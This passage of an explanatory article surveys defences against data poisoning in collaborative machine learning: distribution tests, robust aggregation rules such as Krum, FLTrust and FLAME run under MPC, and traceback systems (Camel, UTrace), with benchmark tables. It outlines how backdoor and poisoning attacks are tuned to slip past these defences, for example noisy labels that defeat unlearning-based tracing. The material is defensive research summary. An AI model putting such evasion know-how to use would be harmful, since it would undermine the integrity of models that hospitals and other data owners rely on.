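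A more basic problem is that SafeNet coped with moderate differences between the owners' data, but its robustness broke down when most owners had data from only a few classes. In that case, the models' average accuracy on the joint validation data was 17 percent. Chaudhari and colleagues advise against using SafeNet in such cases and point out that the owners would discover the problem before committing many resources to training.

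Average accuracy may not reveal a smaller mismatch. Suppose only one of the five hospitals treats a rare tumour. Its model may be the only one that recognises the tumour, and the other four would outvote it. A model trained on the hospitals' pooled records could have learned to recognise it. Voting therefore relies on most owners being honest and having enough relevant data to answer the question.

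### Comparing the owners' data

Servers can also test whether one owner's records look statistically different from the others'. In the earlier smoking example, a fifth hospital added 100 invented records of smokers to 900 honest records from four other hospitals. Suppose that half of the 900 patients smoke and that the fifth hospital also contributes 200 genuine records, half of them from smokers. Its share of smokers is then 200 out of 300, or 67 percent, compared with 50 percent elsewhere. A standard test divides this difference by the variation one would expect from chance:

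z = (a − b) / √(q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

Here a and b are the two shares of smokers, q is the share in the combined data, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of records. The result is about 5, and chance alone rarely produces a value above 3.

This is easy to compute on secret shares. If each record has a 1 for a smoker and a 0 for a non-smoker, the servers can count smokers using only addition. They can compare the square of z with 9 to avoid computing a square root, and reveal only whether the hospital passed.

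Holmes (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) is a system for efficient distribution testing in secure collaborative learning. Rose and colleagues mention it among the input checks that can mitigate certain poisoning attacks but cannot prevent them all.

A test covers only the quantities its designers chose. In the backdoor example, a test of the corner pixel would detect the attack, since that pixel is white in the poisoned images and black in genuine ones. A test of average brightness or label proportions might miss it. Tests can also miss a small attack because its effect falls within normal variation, as happened in Hayes and Ohrimenko's census experiment.

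The tests also need something reliable to compare against, either a trusted reference or a majority of honest owners with similar patients. An honest hospital in a region where many people smoke could fail the test above, so the consortium would have to ask the hospital for an explanation before rejecting its data.

### Combining updates robustly

In federated learning, researchers have proposed many rules for combining updates so that one extreme update does not ruin the average. One well-known rule, Krum, selects the update with the closest neighbours.

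Suppose five owners each send a single number as an update, and the server expects at most one of the updates to be malicious. For each update, Krum adds up the distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, where n is the number of updates and f is the expected number of malicious ones, so here it uses the two nearest.

| Update | Distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 and 3 | 4 |
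| 11 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 13 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| 16 | 3 and 5 | 8 |
| 90 | 74 and 77 | 151 |

Krum picks 11, which has the lowest score, whereas the average would be 28.

A robust aggregation rule such as Krum has to compare individual updates, but secure aggregation reveals only their sum. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) solves this with two servers. Each data owner splits its update into two additive shares, one for each server. The servers subtract the shares of each pair of updates and use random triples to compute the squared distances, which only one server sees. That server applies such a rule to the distances and secret-shares the resulting weights. The other server learns only the weighted sum of the updates, which it publishes.

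An owner uploads at most about twice as much data as without this protection and does not have to interact with other owners. The protection requires that the servers are passive and do not collude with each other, and that fewer than half of the owners are malicious.

One server sees the distances, which He and colleagues consider a minor leak because a distance reveals little about an update with a million entries. It reveals more about a linear model with ten coefficients. In either case, the server could learn which hospitals have similar data.

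The result is exactly what the same rule would produce without cryptography, so an attack that defeats Krum there also defeats it inside MPC. The aim, according to He and colleagues, was to make existing and future rules compatible with secure aggregation, not to develop new defences against such attacks.

Attackers can adapt to a rule if they know or guess how it works. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues describes attacks in which the attacker searches for a harmful update that is no farther from the honest updates than the honest updates are from one another. In another attack, the attacker adjusts the malicious updates until Krum is likely to select one of them.

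*SAFEFL* (Gehlhar, Marx and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 combining rules against seven attacks. The task was to recognise activities such as walking from the smartphone data of 30 people, six of whom were malicious. The table shows the model's accuracy for five of the rules. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each entry before averaging. FLAME filters updates by the distances between them. FLTrust has a trusted party compute its own update from a small clean dataset and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to it.

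| Rule | No attack | False labels | Attack fitted to Krum | Attack fitted to trimmed mean | Attack fitted to FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 97% | 74% | 95% | 69% | 96% |
| Krum | 88% | 91% | 65% | 91% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 95% | 93% | 95% | 71% | 91% |
| FLTrust | 96% | 96% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| FLAME | 95% | 95% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

Krum and the trimmed mean each did worst against the attack designed for it, while FLTrust held up against its own. FLAME also did well, but none of the seven attacks was designed for it, so its result is weaker evidence of robustness. The test measured only overall accuracy, which is a poor indicator of whether a backdoor attack succeeded. Under the one backdoor attack in the study, even the plain average kept 95 percent accuracy.

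Gehlhar and colleagues chose FLTrust for their MPC version because it offered the best balance of accuracy and resource use. The table shows the resources used over 50 rounds.

| Servers and security | Plain average | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Three, at most one corrupt, passive | 1 GB, 0.12 hours | 16 GB, 0.27 hours |
| Three, at most one corrupt, active | 4 GB, 0.33 hours | 63 GB, 0.49 hours |
| Two, one possibly corrupt, passive | 82 GB, 0.38 hours | 1,280 GB, 0.65 hours |
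| Two, one possibly corrupt, active | 1,216 GB, 3.56 hours | 19,087 GB, 8.27 hours |

In all four settings, FLTrust needs about 16 times as much communication as a plain average. Moving from three passive servers to two actively secure ones increases FLTrust's communication more than a thousandfold. FLTrust also depends on the clean dataset. This dataset contained only 100 samples in the experiments, but the hospitals would have to agree on someone to supply and verify them.

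Rules that compare every pair of updates become very slow for large networks. In *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured a private version of FLAME with 32 owners and a network of 11 million parameters. One round took about four hours and 17 terabytes of communication between the servers.

The ABBR framework shortens the updates before comparing them. Both servers generate the same random table of plus and minus signs, which need not be secret. Each number in the shortened update is the sum of all the original entries after applying one set of signs from the table. For example, the update (3, 1, 0, 2) with the signs +, −, +, + gives 3 − 1 + 0 + 2 = 4. Because shortening takes only addition and subtraction, each server can do it on its own shares without communicating.

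For 32 owners, 2,332 such numbers replace the 11 million entries. After rescaling, the squared distances between the shortened updates are, with high probability, within 10 percent of the true ones. The servers use these distances to decide which updates to accept and then average the accepted updates at full length. This reduced the round to 133 seconds and less than 4 gigabytes.

Small errors in the distances may let a malicious update through. If an accepted update's norm is above the median, ABBR therefore shrinks the update to the smallest norm in the round. This limits the damage but can also weaken an honest hospital's update if its patients are unusual. By default, the servers learn the factor by which they shrink each update, though they can keep it hidden with extra work. Zhang, Fang and colleagues report that ABBR resists attacks almost as well as the slower versions of the same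 rules. ABBR still requires that the servers follow the protocol and do not collude, and that a majority of owners are honest.

### Removing one owner at a time

Some poisoned data will get past any of these defences. Traceback starts when a user reports a suspicious wrong answer from the model, and tries to identify the owner whose data caused it. Rose and colleagues argue that a private system should name owners but hide the scores of individual records, because those scores could reveal which records were in the training data.

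Camel, the first traceback system for MPC training, removes each data owner's influence in turn and checks whether the error disappears. Retraining the model without each owner's data would take too long, so Camel uses approximate unlearning. It briefly trains the model further on the owner's records, with labels that make every class equally likely. If the model then becomes much less confident in its wrong answer, the owner is a suspect.

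The method works well if one owner contributed all the poison but less well if several did. In an idealised analysis by Rose and colleagues, unlearning one owner changes the model's confidence in the attacker's answer from c to

c + s(1/C − c),

where s is that owner's share of the poison and C is the number of classes. With ten classes and a single poisoned owner, the confidence falls from 100 to 10 percent. If four owners contributed equal amounts, it falls only to 77.5 percent, which may still be noticeable. But an attacker can add noise to the labels so that the model is never very confident in the wrong answer. If the confidence is 20 percent to begin with, unlearning one of the four owners lowers it to 17.5 percent, a change that is easy to miss.

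Full retraining would make this problem worse. If two owners have planted the same backdoor, a model retrained without one owner's data still learns the backdoor from the other's. Approximate unlearning at least pushes the model away from the backdoor.

### Scoring owners by their gradients

UTrace, Rose and colleagues' own system, uses gradients instead of removing anyone's data. Gradients show how a record changes the model's coefficients during training. UTrace computes the change that would strengthen the reported wrong answer and looks for training records that changed the coefficients in the same direction.

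It measures this with the cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If the wrong answer corresponds to the push (3, 4), a record with the push (6, 8) has a similarity of 1, and a record with (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. UTrace repeats the comparison at several points during training, called checkpoints, and adds up the results:

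score = Σ η_t · cos(g_t, e_t),

where g_t is the record's gradient at checkpoint t, e_t is the gradient for the wrong answer, and η_t is the step size. A record's score at a given checkpoint does not depend on whether other owners submitted copies of it, so spreading the poison over several owners does less to hide it.

UTrace averages only the highest scores among an owner's records, 32 of them in most of the tests, because averaging all the scores would dilute the signal. Suppose an owner has 5,000 records, of which 50 are poisoned and score 0.9, while the rest score 0. The average of all the scores is 0.009, while the average of the top 32 is 0.9.

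In tests with photographs and four poisoned owners, raising this number from 32 to 64 reduced the detection rate for a simple backdoor from nearly 100 percent to less than 40 percent, but 256 worked best for another attack. The operators have to choose the number without knowing which attack they will face.

The owners will probably have left by the time of an investigation, so the servers save the gradients in secret-shared form during training. To save space, they keep gradients for only the last one or two layers of the network and shorten them with random projections similar to ABBR's. For 50,000 photographs, 50 checkpoints and 64 numbers per gradient, they must store 160 million shared numbers.

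Rose and colleagues tested UTrace on photographs, clothing images, film reviews and malware, with ten kinds of attack and, in most tests, ten owners. They set the accusation threshold so that about 0.1 percent of innocent owners would exceed it. The table shows how many of the poisoned owners UTrace accused and how many approximate unlearning, the method behind Camel, accused.

| Data and attack | UTrace, one poisoned owner | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one | Unlearning, four |
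|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, simple backdoor | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs, backdoor with noisy labels | 99.5% | 95.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Photographs, backdoor with correct labels | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |
| Photographs, one target, correct labels | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Clothing, false labels | 92.2% | 44.7% | 58.3% | 0.7% |
| Film reviews, backdoor in the writing style | 100% | 85.2% | 85.9% | 4.7% |
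| Malware, backdoor in randomly chosen features | 32.8% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 0% |

UTrace is clearly better in most of these cases, especially when four owners share the poison. Both methods struggle with attacks that leave the labels correct and change the images only slightly, though unlearning did better on one of these. Rose and colleagues designed the noisy labels specifically to defeat unlearning, but they did not design an equally specific attack on UTrace. They expect one may be possible, because poison could affect the early layers of a network without pointing directly towards the wrong answer.

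UTrace wrongly flagged at most 0.4 percent of innocent owners in any test. The rate for unlearning reached 2.5 percent, for the simple backdoor on photographs. With nine innocent hospitals, a 2.5 percent rate would lead to at least one false accusation in up to about one investigation in five, compared with one in a hundred at the intended rate of 0.1 percent.

The low rates come from favourable conditions. The owners in the tests had almost the same mix of classes. The researchers set the thresholds using models trained on clean data, but a consortium may not have data that it knows to be clean. A hospital whose patients differ from the others' might also get a high score for a model error that poisoning did not cause, so its partners should treat an accusation as a reason to check its files.

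UTrace can also rank the owners without flagging any as poisoned, and the ranking is often more useful. In the attack on one photograph with correct labels, the top-ranked owner was always a poisoned one, even though the threshold missed many poisoned owners. However, the ranking always puts some owner first, even when the error has nothing to do with poisoning.

Most of the extra computing happens during training, when the servers compute and store the gradients. For the photographs, on a fast local network, UTrace's preparation took 374 hours with passive security and 1,372 hours, or 57 days, with active security. Camel's took 696 and 2,734 hours, respectively. After that, an actively secure trace took UTrace about 190 to 220 seconds and Camel 27 seconds. On a simulated long-distance network, UTrace took more than six hours and Camel 73 minutes. Rose and colleagues describe UTrace's preparation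 as a fraction of what the MPC training itself requires, but 57 days of extra computing is still a lot for an investigation that may never happen.

UTrace assumes that only a minority of the owners are malicious and that honest records do not push the model strongly towards the attacker's answer. The person who reports the error must also be honest, because a false report could incriminate an innocent owner. Rose and colleagues suggest cryptographic commitments as a defence against false reports.

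Tracing also requires someone to notice an error. A doctor may recognise a clearly wrong diagnosis, but a bank may never learn that a customer it rejected would have repaid the loan. Poisoned records that expose another hospital's patient may cause no visible error, and then nobody would have a reason to start a trace.
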